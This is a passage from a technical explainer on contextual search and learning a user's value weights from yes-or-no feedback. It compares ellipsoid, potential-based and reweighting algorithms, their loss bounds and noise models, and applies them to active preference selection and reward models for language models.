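The new potential, Tr √Σ, also goes back to the first idea in this line of work, because it is a kind of length, like the perimeter. It is the sum of the ellipsoid's radii, which is half of V₁ for the smallest box around the ellipsoid. Unlike the perimeter, it works for long slivers, because halving the radius in a narrow direction reduces the sum by half of that radius, however long the other radii are.

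Cosson and colleagues use the same potential for a broker who offers one price to a seller and a buyer and sees only whether they trade. When a trade fails, the broker doesn't learn who refused. Their algorithm's total loss is at most 4,096√d + 1, compared with the best previous bound of O(d·6^d), but they don't give an efficient way to run it. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra suggested the first proof of the O(√d) rate for this problem. Cosson and colleagues then simplified the proof, worked out the connection to the version with a prior, and formalised all the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

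### How √d and d can both be lower bounds

A total loss of 12√d is compatible with the Ω(d) lower bound that Liu and colleagues give for the symmetric loss, because the two results rely on different assumptions about how large the weights can be.

In the Ω(d) bound, each weight can be anything from −1 to 1, regardless of the others. Nature shows the features one at a time, and the first task with each feature can force a loss of 1, for a total of d. In the 12√d bound, the vector θ has length at most 1, so d equally large weights can each be at most 1/√d. Cosson and colleagues recall the standard argument for this case, in which nature sets each weight to 1/√d or −1/√d by tossing a coin. When a feature first appears, any level the learner chooses is off by at least 1/√d on average, which adds up to √d over d features.

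The new algorithm is within a constant factor of the best possible in both cases. If every weight is between −1 and 1, the length of θ is at most √d. The learner can divide all thresholds by √d, run the algorithm, and multiply its levels by √d. The losses grow by the same factor, so the total is at most 12√d × √d = 12d. If the weights are between 0 and 1, the learner can start from the middle of that range, which halves the bound to 6d. With two features, the bound is 12, slightly more than the 10.83 from the method that uses perimeter and area.

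The total loss grows like √d if a longer list of features only divides the same overall concern into finer parts, and like d if every new feature could matter as much to the user as the first.

The Ω(d log log T) lower bound for pricing also assumes that each weight can be as large as 1. When θ has length at most 1, the same argument gives a lower bound of only order √d log log T. With many features, this is well below the loss that Liu and colleagues achieve.

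### Bounds for truthful answers

The table lists the main bounds for answers without errors. Unless otherwise noted, the symmetric bounds apply when θ has length at most 1.

| Loss | Method | Source | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-ball | EllipsoidPricing | Cohen and colleagues | O(d² log(d/ε)) |
| ε-ball | Projected Volume | Lobel and colleagues | O(d log(d/ε)) |
| ε-ball | density updates | *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates* | O(d log(1/ε)) |
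| ε-ball | any method | Lobel and colleagues | Ω(d log(1/(ε√d))) |
| Symmetric | intrinsic volumes, weights from 0 to 1 | Paes Leme and Schneider | O(d⁴) |
| Symmetric | Steiner potential | Liu and colleagues | O(d log d) |
| Symmetric | estimate and matrix | Cosson and colleagues | at most 12√d |
| Symmetric | any method | Cosson and colleagues | at least √d |
| Symmetric | any method, weights from −1 to 1 | Liu and colleagues | Ω(d) |
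| Pricing | EllipsoidPricing | Cohen and colleagues | O(d² log(T/d)) |
| Pricing | Projected Volume | Lobel and colleagues | O(d log(dT)) |
| Pricing | intrinsic volumes, weights from 0 to 1 | Paes Leme and Schneider | O(d⁴ log log(dT)) |
| Pricing | Steiner potential | Liu and colleagues | O(d log log T + d log d) |
| Pricing | any method, weights from 0 to 1 | Paes Leme and Schneider | Ω(d log log T) |

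## How many answers are needed, and which questions to ask

The bounds from the previous sections give a rough idea of how many reactions it takes to train an assistant. Suppose θ has length at most 1, and a level counts as a mistake if it misses the threshold by more than 0.01.

| Features | Mistakes nature can force (leading term) | Tests by EllipsoidPricing, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 50 | about 2,000 |
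| 1,000 | about 1,700 | about 29 million |

The figures for forced mistakes use the leading term of Lobel and colleagues' lower bound, d log₂(1/(ε√d)), without the constant that Ω hides. Working through the d binary searches step by step gives 40 and 1,000 instead. The limit on tests is Cohen and colleagues' formula, 2d² ln(20(d + 1)/ε), which has no hidden constant, though its proof uses generous estimates.

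All these numbers are worst cases. Nature has to choose the tasks carefully to force 50 mistakes, and ordinary tasks may never bring EllipsoidPricing close to 2,000 tests. A user who reacts 20 times a day would need 100 days for 2,000 tests and about 4,000 years for the 29 million.

With many features, much of the gap comes from the ellipsoid method and not from the problem itself. With a thousand features, the 12√d bound of Cosson and colleagues gives at most about 38,000 misses on average. However, unlike EllipsoidPricing, their algorithm uses every reaction and has no rule for when it can stop using them.

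The assistant needs far fewer answers if it can write its own questions. By asking about imaginary tasks that involve only one feature, it can do a separate binary search for each weight. This takes 9 questions per feature when there are ten features, and 12 per feature when there are a thousand. After 90 or 12,000 answers, it knows the threshold to within 0.01 for every possible task.

No other set of yes-or-no questions could do much better. The final estimate must lie within 0.01 of θ, so any one estimate can be close enough for at most 0.01^d of the possible value vectors by volume. The learner therefore needs at least 100^d possible final estimates. Since n answers can lead to at most 2^n estimates, it needs at least 67 answers for ten features and 6,644 for a thousand. The lower bound of about 50 is smaller because it applies only to mistakes, and a learner can get an informative answer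 without making a mistake.

### What one answer can carry

So far, every answer has been a yes or no to a level the learner chose. People also give other kinds of feedback, which reveal different things about θ.

| Answer | What the learner finds out | Cuts | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to a chosen level | whether θ·x is at least y | one, wherever the learner puts it | nothing, given enough different tasks |
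| Thumbs-up, with no level to vary | whether θ·x reaches a fixed, unknown bar | one, at a fixed offset | the scale of θ and of the bar |
| Choice between two options | which option has the higher θ·x | one, through the origin | the scale of θ |
| Demonstration of the best of K options | which option has the highest θ·x | up to K − 1, through the origin | the scale of θ |

Suppose one user has weights of 0.7 on urgency and 0.4 on reversibility, and gives a thumbs-up when the weighted sum reaches 0.5. Another has weights of 1.4 and 0.8 and a threshold of 1.0. They approve of exactly the same tasks, so the learner can't tell them apart from thumbs-ups, however many it collects. It can tell them apart by proposing steps at a chosen level, because the level is in units it knows. On a purely urgent task, the first user accepts steps up to a level of 0.7 and the second up to 1.4.

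In *Active Learning for Contextual Search with Binary Feedback*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2022) use two known levels to find the length of θ. At one fixed level, the learner can find only the direction of θ and the height of the bar as a multiple of θ's length. If that multiple is 0.25 at a level of 0.2 and 0.75 at a level of 0.6, the length of θ is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.8.

A choice between two options with features x₁ and x₂ depends only on whether θ·(x₁ − x₂) is positive. It is equivalent to a reaction to the context x₁ − x₂ with the level fixed at 0. Doubling θ never changes the choice, so an assistant could learn from comparisons that the first user cares 1.75 times as much about urgency as about reversibility, but not how large a step that user would accept. Putting a known amount on one side solves this. For example, "Would you rather have this seat or keep 50 dollars?" asks for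 a yes or no to a price the asker chose.

A demonstration can give more information than a single comparison. If the user picks the best of 100 flights, the assistant gets 99 comparisons at once, though many are redundant, and the choice carries at most log₂ 100 (about 6.6) bits. Recovering θ from best choices is called *inverse linear optimisation*. The navigation service in an earlier section is an example, since it observes which route a driver takes. Cosson and colleagues report that work from 2026 achieves an expected regret of O(√d) for this problem. They achieve the same rate from single bits, so the extra information doesn't improve how these guarantees grow with d. The two losses differ, however, and demonstrations may still greatly reduce the number of answers needed in practice.

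### Learning from corrections

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh apply ellipsoid cuts to a person's corrections of an agent. The agent knows each task's reward R but not the person's general values θ. In their example, R rewards a self-driving car for parking successfully and θ includes courtesy to other drivers, so a car that knew only R might park but block other cars in.

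Each plan open to the agent has a list of features x, such as the share of time it spends in each state. The person wants the plan with the highest (θ + R)·x. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible value vectors, with centre c, and each round goes like this:

1. The agent picks the plan x with the highest (c + R)·x.
2. If this plan is nearly as good as the best one, with a shortfall of at most ε, the person does nothing and the ellipsoid stays the same.
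3. Otherwise, the person demonstrates the best plan, x*.
4. The agent keeps the half of the ellipsoid where (θ − c)·(x* − x) ≥ 0, and encloses it in the smallest possible ellipsoid.

The cut is safe because the correction means that x* beats x by more than ε under the person's true values, while the agent's choice means that x* does not beat x under c. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives (θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε. Every vector that the cut removes differs from the true θ by more than ε/2 in at least one weight. The cuts therefore never remove any part of a small box around θ, so the ellipsoid's volume can't fall below a fixed limit.

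If each weight is between −1 and 1, the person makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) corrections. For ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1,600 with ten features and 19 million with a thousand.

The proof is much shorter than the one for EllipsoidPricing, because the person points out every mistake, which a buyer doesn't. Since the agent cuts only after a mistake, it could use the centroid of the exact knowledge set, and spikes wouldn't be a problem. Each correction would remove at least 1/e of the volume, and the same argument would allow only about 130 corrections with ten features and 13,000 with a thousand. The number of corrections would grow at the same rate as the Ω(d log(1/ε)) lower bound that Amin, Jiang and Singh prove, though finding the centroid takes far more computing.

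If the agent can design the tasks, it needs only O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, however many features there are. It creates a task where the person can either stay in each state or move to a reference state worth 0. The person's complete plan reveals their choice in every state, so one demonstration does a step of binary search for all the weights at once. By changing R, which acts as the level, the agent can find every weight to within 0.01 after seven demonstrations. But with a thousand weights, each demonstration contains a thousand yes-or-no answers, so the person still gives 7,000 answers.

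The method requires the person to check every plan, notice when it falls short of the best plan by more than ε, and know what that best plan is. In practice, people are more likely to demonstrate a single run through the task than a complete plan. A single run depends partly on chance, so the agent has to pool many corrections before each cut, and the bound grows by a factor of order 1/ε², or 10,000 for ε = 0.01. The person also has to start the run at the point where the agent went wrong, since a new run might never reach it.

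An agent that gets few corrections or has low regret may still not have found θ. It is guaranteed to know θ to within ε only if it could no longer make a mistake on any possible task, and it can't make that happen when nature chooses the tasks.

### Skipping questions

Even if the learner can't write the tasks, it may be able to choose which ones to ask about. Chen and colleagues give the example of a laboratory studying radiation therapy doses. Volunteers arrive at random, and the laboratory can turn away anyone whose profile would teach it little. It wants to estimate the right dose to within ε for every kind of patient, using as few trials as possible.

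Their algorithm works in four steps:

1. Find two levels at which roughly half the answers are yes. The learner tests the points one third and two thirds of the way along an interval, and drops an outer third once the answers clearly favour one side.
2. Fix one of these levels and use some early answers to estimate which contexts have thresholds above it.
3. Ask only about contexts whose estimated threshold is close to the level. Update the estimate, narrow the band and repeat.
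4. Do the same at the other level, and combine the two estimates to recover the scale.

The answers contain random errors, so the number of questions grows with a power of 1/ε, not just its logarithm. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm uses O(d³/ε²) questions and O(d³/ε³) contexts. A learner that stays at a fixed level and can't skip contexts needs Ω(d/ε³) answers.

For ε = 0.01, replacing 1/ε³ with 1/ε² reduces the bound by a factor of 100. But the algorithm's bound also has two extra factors of d, which cancel this reduction for ten features (d = 10), since d³/ε² and d/ε³ are then both 10 million. The algorithm's bound is clearly better only if ε is well below 1/d².

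In simulations, skipping helped more than this suggests. Chen and colleagues compared their algorithm with one that used the same two levels but asked about every context. Halving the error took about four times as many answers with skipping and between 9 and 60 times as many without it. Skipping just one context for every two questions made the estimates much more accurate.

However, a learner can also get the 1/ε² rate without skipping, by varying the level. The random-price method of Amin and colleagues, described in the first section, turns each reaction into an estimate that is right on average. If the buyer's random errors are bounded and average out to zero, the seller's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers. This method doesn't depend on how many random contexts fall close to the boundary between yes and no. Chen and colleagues think varying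 the level alone is unlikely to help much because few contexts do. Their lower bound shows the disadvantage of a fixed level, but it isn't evidence that a learner has to skip.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

AI researchers have tried the idea behind adaptive conjoint surveys on language models. They chose each comparison so that either reply would rule out many of the weights that were still possible.

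*Active Preference-based Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) estimates how much a simulated user cares about harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The three weights add up to 1, which fixes the scale by convention. In each round, the method picks the pair of responses that splits the remaining probability most evenly. It then multiplies the probability of weights that agree with the answer by 0.7 and the probability of the rest by 0.3, so a wrong answer doesn't rule anything out for good. The table compares how often the estimated weights predicted the wrong choice when pairs were picked this way and when they were picked at random.

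| Answers | Random pairs, no errors | Chosen pairs, no errors | Random pairs, about 10% errors | Chosen pairs, about 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3% | 2.7% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 4.9% | 0.3% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 1.4% |

When the answers contained no errors, 20 well-chosen questions worked better than 100 random ones, but with errors they worked slightly worse. Choosing questions can also give worse results than asking the same number at random. When Oh, Lee and Ok used a more conventional way of updating the weights on a summary-writing task, 25.6% of predictions were wrong after 20 error-free answers to chosen questions, compared with 15.7% for random ones.

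Training a language model on comparisons is a much larger problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that is more selective about which pairs to compare, using a model with nine billion parameters at Google DeepMind. The model generated 16 responses to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which response in each pair would win, and the algorithm selected the pair for which the networks' predictions differed most. For a question about the sentiment of a text, it would select "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

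This method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. But ordinary RLHF used only comparisons collected before training, while the new method kept updating the model as answers came in. Updating this way with randomly chosen pairs also beat ordinary RLHF by a wide margin, so only part of the tenfold reduction comes from asking better questions. Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold reduction at a million comparisons by extending the fitted curves well beyond their data.

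*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) collected responses from 30 language models and compared several ways of choosing which two to show a judge. The baselines included random pairs and a popular method that scores four responses per prompt. The best methods got similar or better results with as little as one sixth of the data. They chose pairs in which one response was probably much better than the other, since these make good training examples. In contextual search, by contrast, the best question is usually one whose answer is hard to predict. So a question that teaches the learner a lot about θ may not be the one that improves the language model most.

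*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage in actively selecting pairs of responses over choosing them at random. The study trained four models with up to seven billion parameters using direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Its selection method chose the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. The method did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed when it trained on random pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses are already varied enough for a random pair to be informative.

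The conflicting results may be due to the training methods. Asghari and colleagues found that versions without a reward model weren't competitive with their own version, and Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method. In all three 2026 experiments, reward models or language models supplied the answers, so the experiments show savings in simulated labels, and how much human effort the methods would save is still unknown.

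Binary search always converges on some value, even if the answers don't come from a stable preference. In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to choose between outcomes that harm different groups. They used the answers to estimate a number p, which is 1 for someone who cares only about average harm and infinite for someone who cares only about the worst-off group. Their version of binary search took at most 10 questions on average. But when the search started at p = 1, the estimates mostly ended up near 1, and when it started at infinity, they tended to be much higher. Becquey and colleagues suspect that the models' answers followed whatever the early questions seemed to favour.

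### Sparse values and nonlinear rules

Most people probably care about only a few of the features an assistant could track. If at most s of the d weights are nonzero, the values are *s-sparse*. Liu and colleagues prove a bound of Õ(s²) on the total symmetric loss for s-sparse values, where the tilde means the bound leaves out logarithmic factors in s and d. If only five of a thousand features matter, s² is 25.

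When this result appeared in 2020, the best general bound was O(d log d), so sparsity made a large difference. The newer bound of 12√d reduces the advantage. Ignoring constants and logarithms, s² is smaller than √d only if s is below the fourth root of d, which is about 5.6 for a thousand features. In the advertising data from an earlier section, 23 of 1,024 features mattered, so s² is 529 and √d is 32. The general algorithm has the better guarantee in that case, even though it doesn't use the sparsity.

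The sparse result is a special case of a theorem about *hypothesis classes*, which are sets of possible rules for turning a context into a threshold. The rules don't have to be weighted sums. A user might judge each task only by its most pressing feature, so that the threshold is the largest of the products θᵢxᵢ instead of their sum. The value vectors consistent with this user's reactions may not form a convex set, so the geometric methods from the previous sections no longer work.

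Liu and colleagues count rules instead of measuring volume. Roughly, a class has *covering dimension* d if about (1/ε)^d rules are enough to approximate every rule in it to within ε. A sparse class has a small covering dimension because only s weights can vary once we know which features matter, and choosing the features adds only a logarithmic term.

The algorithm keeps every rule that has not contradicted the reactions by more than a small margin. This margin is similar to the way the Steiner potential inflates the knowledge set. The algorithm finds the median of the thresholds these rules predict and chooses a level slightly above or below it by coin toss. One of the two levels is certain to give good progress. The total loss is O(d²) for any class with covering dimension d.

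### What d means for a neural reward model

To apply any of these bounds to a reward model, we need to know what to count as a feature. In the simplest reward models that Asghari and colleagues tested, a large network turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. If the network stays fixed, this is the linear model, where x is the embedding, θ is the final weights, and d is the length of the embedding. If d were 4,000, EllipsoidPricing might need about 510 million tests, even though it can choose its levels, which a learner that sees only comparisons can't do.

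In practice, training usually changes the large network too, so the features shift while the learner is estimating their weights. Setting d to nine billion to count every parameter doesn't help, because the bounds are useless at that size. For ε = 0.01, the lower bound's leading term already falls to zero at 10,000 features. With that many weights of equal size, no single weight can cause a miss of 0.01.

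Yet fewer than 20,000 comparisons clearly improved the model, so the number of parameters must be a poor measure of how much it had left to learn. Covering dimension is a better measure in principle, since it counts different rules rather than parameter settings. The bound for learning from a prior may be even more relevant, because it depends on how uncertain the learner is at the start. A pretrained network already distinguishes a polite answer from a rude one, so it mainly has to learn from people's comparisons how much the difference matters.

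That uncertainty is hard to measure in a large network. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee on the number of comparisons that depends on the difficulty of the particular problem, and presents it as the first of its kind for choosing comparisons. But according to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), methods that choose comparisons by statistical design often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and researchers haven't fully studied how good these approximations are.

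The ensemble of Asghari and colleagues has a more specific weakness. Its 100 networks all take the same embedding as input, so they can disagree only about how to use the information in it. Suppose the embedding contains nothing about privacy, and two responses differ only in how much private information they reveal. Each network would give both responses the same score. The networks wouldn't disagree about this pair, so the algorithm would have no reason to ask about it.

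## Answers with random noise

Apart from a few results for answers with random errors, all the guarantees so far assume truthful answers. But people misread questions, tap the wrong button, or feel more cautious on some days than others. As the first section noted, one mistaken "too much" can rule out the true θ for good, and the learner then keeps narrowing its estimate around a wrong value.

In the travel example with two features, the true weights were 0.7 on urgency and 0.4 on reversibility. Suppose the user wrongly says "too much" to the first level, 0.5, on the task with x = (1, 0), whose threshold is 0.7. If the same task keeps coming up, the assistant tries 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, and the user truthfully says "fine" each time. After ten answers, the assistant places the threshold between 0.499 and 0.5, about 0.2 too low.

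The error then spreads to the second weight. A task with x = (0.6, 0.8) has a threshold of 0.74. With a first weight of 0.5, the assistant can explain that threshold only if the second weight is 0.55. For a task with x = (0, 1), it therefore tries about 0.55, although the user accepts only 0.4. The user truthfully says "too much", but the assistant doesn't discover its mistake. Every level it tries splits the knowledge set, so some vectors remain whatever the user says, and later cuts only shrink the set around a wrong answer.

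Even infrequent errors can cause this. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, a search that takes 16 answers has an 81% chance of at least one error.

### Random flips and threshold noise

A *random flip* reverses the answer with a fixed probability p, which is below 1/2 and doesn't depend on the level. This is a good model of slips such as tapping the wrong button. With *threshold noise*, the user answers truthfully, but the threshold in each round is θ·x plus a random amount with mean zero. This is a better model of changes in mood.

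The table compares flips (p = 0.1) with normally distributed threshold noise (standard deviation σ = 0.1). The usual threshold is 0.60, and an answer counts as wrong if it differs from the one this threshold would give.

| Level | Correct answer | Wrong with random flips | Wrong with threshold noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | fine | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | fine | 10% | 16% |
| 0.58 | fine | 10% | 42% |
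| 0.62 | too much | 10% | 42% |
| 0.80 | too much | 10% | 2% |

With threshold noise, most errors occur near the threshold. A good learner chooses most of its levels there, so the answers it receives become less reliable as it improves.

### Asking the same question again

The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. The table shows how many repeats reduce the chance of a wrong majority to 1% when answers flip at random, and how many answers a seven-step binary search then takes.

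| Chance of a flip | Repeats per question | Answers for seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 35 |
| 0.4 | 133 | 931 |

Even then, the whole search has a 6% or 7% chance of making at least one wrong cut. Majority voting also wastes questions, because it repeats each one the same number of times even when the early answers are clear. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a formula for the fewest answers a noisy binary search needs on average. For seven steps and a 7% chance of error, it gives about 15 answers with p = 0.1 and 290 with p = 0.4, though the formula is exact only for very long searches.

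Threshold noise makes the last steps of the search much harder. When σ = 0.1 and the level is 0.01 below the threshold, the user says "fine" only 54% of the time, so a majority vote needs about 850 repeats. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) studies searches in which the chance of a yes depends on the level. The leading term of its bound gives about 1,500 answers for the whole seven-step search.

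Repetition works only if the same task comes up again and the errors are independent. If the user misunderstands a question in the same way each time, the vote will be wrong too. Errors with no statistical pattern need other methods, which the next section covers.

### Reweighting instead of cutting

Liu and colleagues handle random flips with an algorithm that never rules out a value vector. It starts with a fine grid of vectors that all have equal weight, and each round goes like this:

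1. Work out the threshold that each vector predicts, and find the weighted median of these predictions.
2. Choose a random level within 1/T of the median.
3. Multiply the weight of every vector that agrees with the answer by 1 − p′, and the weight of every other vector by p′.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The number p′ can be anything between p and 1/2. For a small example, suppose p is 0.1 and p′ is 0.3, the multipliers Oh, Lee and Ok used in the previous section. There are five possible thresholds. The true one is 0.7, and the first answer is wrong.

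| Answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.5 |
| "too much" at 0.51 (wrong) | 26% | 26% | 26% | 11% | 11% | 0.3 |
| "fine" at 0.31 | 16% | 16% | 37% | 16% | 16% | 0.5 |
| "fine" at 0.51 | 11% | 11% | 26% | 26% | 26% | 0.7 |

Two truthful answers are enough to bring the median to the true threshold. A learner that had cut its range of candidates after the first answer could never have reached that threshold.

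The proof uses as its potential 1 divided by the weight of the grid vector closest to θ. Whenever the median misses the threshold by more than 2/T, the potential falls on average by a fixed fraction, about 10% in this example. If p′ were equal to p, the average fall would be zero, so the proof requires the algorithm to assume more errors than there really are. The potential can't go below 1, because a weight can't exceed 1, so the median can miss by more than 2/T in only O(d log T) rounds, and the regret is of the same order.

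As p approaches 1/2, the bound on the number of inaccurate rounds grows in proportion to 1/(1/2 − p)². For three features and a million rounds, the proof gives a bound of about 1,000 inaccurate rounds when p = 0.1 and 20,000 when p = 0.4. No computer could run the algorithm in this form, because the grid would contain about 10³⁶ vectors.

For the symmetric loss, Liu and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't depend on the number of rounds, T. This version of the algorithm keeps separate weights for coarse and fine scales, and picks the scale by finding the narrowest range of thresholds that holds nearly all the weight. According to Sakaue, the bound is of order d²⁵. With three features, d²⁵ is about 850 billion, far more than an assistant could lose by guessing for a million rounds.

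Sakaue reduces the bound to order √d/κ², where κ = 1 − 2p, and proves that no algorithm can achieve a better rate. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and doesn't need to know p. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 makes the bound 16 times as large.

We can derive this rate from Sakaue's main theorem. The learner moves its estimate up or down according to each answer, so a flipped answer moves it the wrong way. We count the loss in a round as positive if the answer is truthful and negative if it is flipped. If L is the expected total loss, the truthful rounds contribute (1 − p)L on average and the flipped rounds −pL, so the expected sum is (1 − 2p)L = κL. The theorem limits this sum to order √d + √(√d · F), where F is the loss in the flipped rounds and averages pL. Therefore κL is at most of order √d + √(√d · pL), and solving for L gives O(√d/κ²).

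### The best price when the threshold varies

When yes or no answers are flipped at random, the learner's target is still θ·x. *Logarithmic Regret in Feature-based Dynamic Pricing* (Xu and Wang, 2021) points out that noise in the threshold does move the target under the pricing loss.

In the example with an average threshold of 0.60 and σ = 0.1, a seller who charges 0.60 makes a sale half the time and earns 0.30 per round on average. Charging 0.48 instead makes a sale 88% of the time and earns about 0.425, the most any price can earn. If the average threshold is 0, however, the best price is above it, because a price of 0 earns nothing and a higher price sometimes sells.

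Researchers therefore measure regret against the best expected revenue of a seller who knows θ and the noise distribution, but not the noise in the current round. Cohen and colleagues explain that comparing the learner with each round's actual threshold would be too demanding, because every algorithm's regret would then grow in proportion to T. In the example, even a seller who knows θ and the noise distribution would lose 0.175 per round by that standard.

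With the pricing loss and this much noise, even an assistant with zero regret would hear "too much" about 12% of the time.

### Shallow cuts and EllipsoidEXP4

Cohen and colleagues adapted EllipsoidPricing to threshold noise by adding a safety margin to each cut. Their algorithm, ShallowPricing, uses a margin of √2·σ·ln T, which is large enough to cover the noise in all T rounds with probability at least 1 − 1/T. If the buyer accepts a price y, the seller concludes only that θ·x is at least y minus the margin. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that θ·x is at most y plus the margin. The seller also lowers its exploit prices by the margin.

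These cuts are called shallow because they remove less than half of the ellipsoid. If a cut is too shallow, rounding up to a new ellipsoid puts back everything the cut removed. The tolerance ε must therefore be at least 4d times the margin. The proof then guarantees only a tenth of the usual progress per test, so its upper bound on the number of tests is ten times as large.

ShallowPricing keeps the O(Rd² ln(T/d)) regret of EllipsoidPricing only if σ is at most of order Rd/(T ln T). With three features, R = 1, a million rounds and the usual tolerance, σ can be at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸. If σ is 0.1 instead, the margin is nearly 2, the width of the whole initial range of thresholds. The tolerance would then have to be about 23, so the seller would never run a test.

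For larger noise, Cohen and colleagues combine ShallowPricing with EXP4, the general method that keeps a score for every value vector on a grid. In their algorithm, EllipsoidEXP4, the seller makes shallow cuts while the width is above ε. When the width is smaller, EXP4 chooses the price, and the algorithm resets EXP4's scores after every cut. Narrowing the range first reduces EXP4's regret, which depends on how many different prices its vectors produce.

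The table shows how the regret grows with T, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of features.

| Noise σ | σ for a million rounds | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| constant | for example, 0.1 | T^(2/3) |
| 1/√T | 0.001 | T^(1/2) |
| 1/T^(2/3) | 0.0001 | T^(4/9) |
| approaching 0 | approaching 0 | ln T |

The seller has to know a bound on σ in advance. In the noisy simulations described earlier, ShallowPricing had 735 more regret than EllipsoidPricing when there were two features and 735 less when there were five. These differences are small compared with how much both algorithms outperformed EXP4. So the safety margin made little difference on ordinary random products when the noise was far above the level the theorem covers.

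### How much depends on knowing the noise

Xu and Wang's 2021 paper shows that a seller can do much better if it knows the exact distribution of the threshold noise. Their algorithm works for any sequence of contexts, and each round goes like this:

1. Estimate the average threshold from the current estimate of θ.
2. Charge the price that would be best if this estimate were correct.
3. Work out how likely the buyer's answer was, and adjust the estimate of θ to make that answer more likely.

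The regret is O(d log T) for distributions such as the normal and the logistic, because expected revenue is nearly flat around the best price. An error of size e in the estimated threshold therefore loses only about e². After n answers, e² is of order 1/n, and adding up 1/n over all rounds gives log T. Under the symmetric loss, the errors would add up to order √T, so even a very good estimator would lose about 200 in a million rounds on one repeated task with σ = 0.1.

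Noise also gives the seller information. Even at a cautious price, some buyers now refuse, and the seller can tell from their share how far the price is below the average threshold, without separate tests. This means the guarantee gets worse as the noise shrinks. For normal noise, the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of thresholds divided by σ.

The seller can no longer guarantee logarithmic regret if they don't know σ. Xu and Wang prove that regret can then be at least √T/24,000, even if the seller knows θ, knows that the noise is normal and sees the same context every round. This bound is only about 0.04 for a million rounds, so it shows how fast regret grows but not how large it would be in practice.

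If a seller charges the average threshold, buyers accept half the time whatever σ is, so their answers contain no information about σ. When the average threshold is 1.25 and σ is 1, the best price is almost exactly 1.25. The seller therefore has to charge a worse price to find out whether σ is really 1.

Later work assumes even less about the noise. *Towards Agnostic Feature-based Dynamic Pricing* (Xu and Wang, 2022) makes no assumptions about its distribution and proves an upper bound of O(T^(3/4)) and a lower bound of Ω(T^(2/3)) on regret. *Optimal Contextual Pricing under Agnostic Non-Lipschitz Demand* (Xu and Wang, 2026) closes this gap for random contexts that vary in every direction, with an algorithm that has regret of order T^(2/3). The algorithm works even if the chance of a sale jumps at certain prices, as it might if many buyers refuse to pay more than a round number.

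That algorithm first charges random prices for T^(2/3) rounds to estimate θ. It then measures every price as a distance above or below the estimated threshold, and learns how often buyers accept at each point on a grid of these distances. It sets each price slightly below the one corresponding to its grid point, which guarantees that the observed acceptance rate lies between the true rates at two neighbouring points, even if the rate jumps between them.

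*Minimax-Optimal Semiparametric Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Multimodal Revenue* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows any sequence of contexts but assumes that the acceptance curve is smooth. A number β measures the smoothness. Roughly, β = 1 means the curve has no jumps, and β = 2 means its slope has none either. The best possible rate is T^((β+1)/(2β+1)), which approaches √T as β grows.

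The table ignores constants, logarithmic factors in the powers of T, and the number of features.

| What the seller knows about the noise | Contexts | Growth of regret | Value at T = 1,000,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact distribution | any | log T | 14 | Xu and Wang, 2021 |
| normal, σ unknown | random | at least √T | 1,000 | Xu and Wang, 2021 |
| smooth curve, β = 2 | any | T^(3/5) | 4,000 | Gong and colleagues |
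| smooth curve, β = 1 | any | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | Gong and colleagues |
| only that it is bounded | random | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | Xu and Wang, 2026 |

Knowing the noise matters so much here because the best price depends on the whole acceptance curve. Sakaue's algorithm works without this knowledge because random flips don't move the threshold.

### The noise curve in reward models

Reward models for language models usually assume that threshold noise is logistic, meaning that it has a bell-shaped distribution with slightly heavier tails than the normal. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the reward of A minus the reward of B. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that this amounts to adding logistic noise to g. Training the reward model is then logistic regression on these reward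 differences.

Truthful comparisons can't determine the scale of θ, but the assumed curve makes it possible to estimate that scale from how often people choose each response. The estimated gap is 1 if people pick A 73% of the time and 2 if they pick it 88% of the time. These estimates are only as reliable as the assumed curve.

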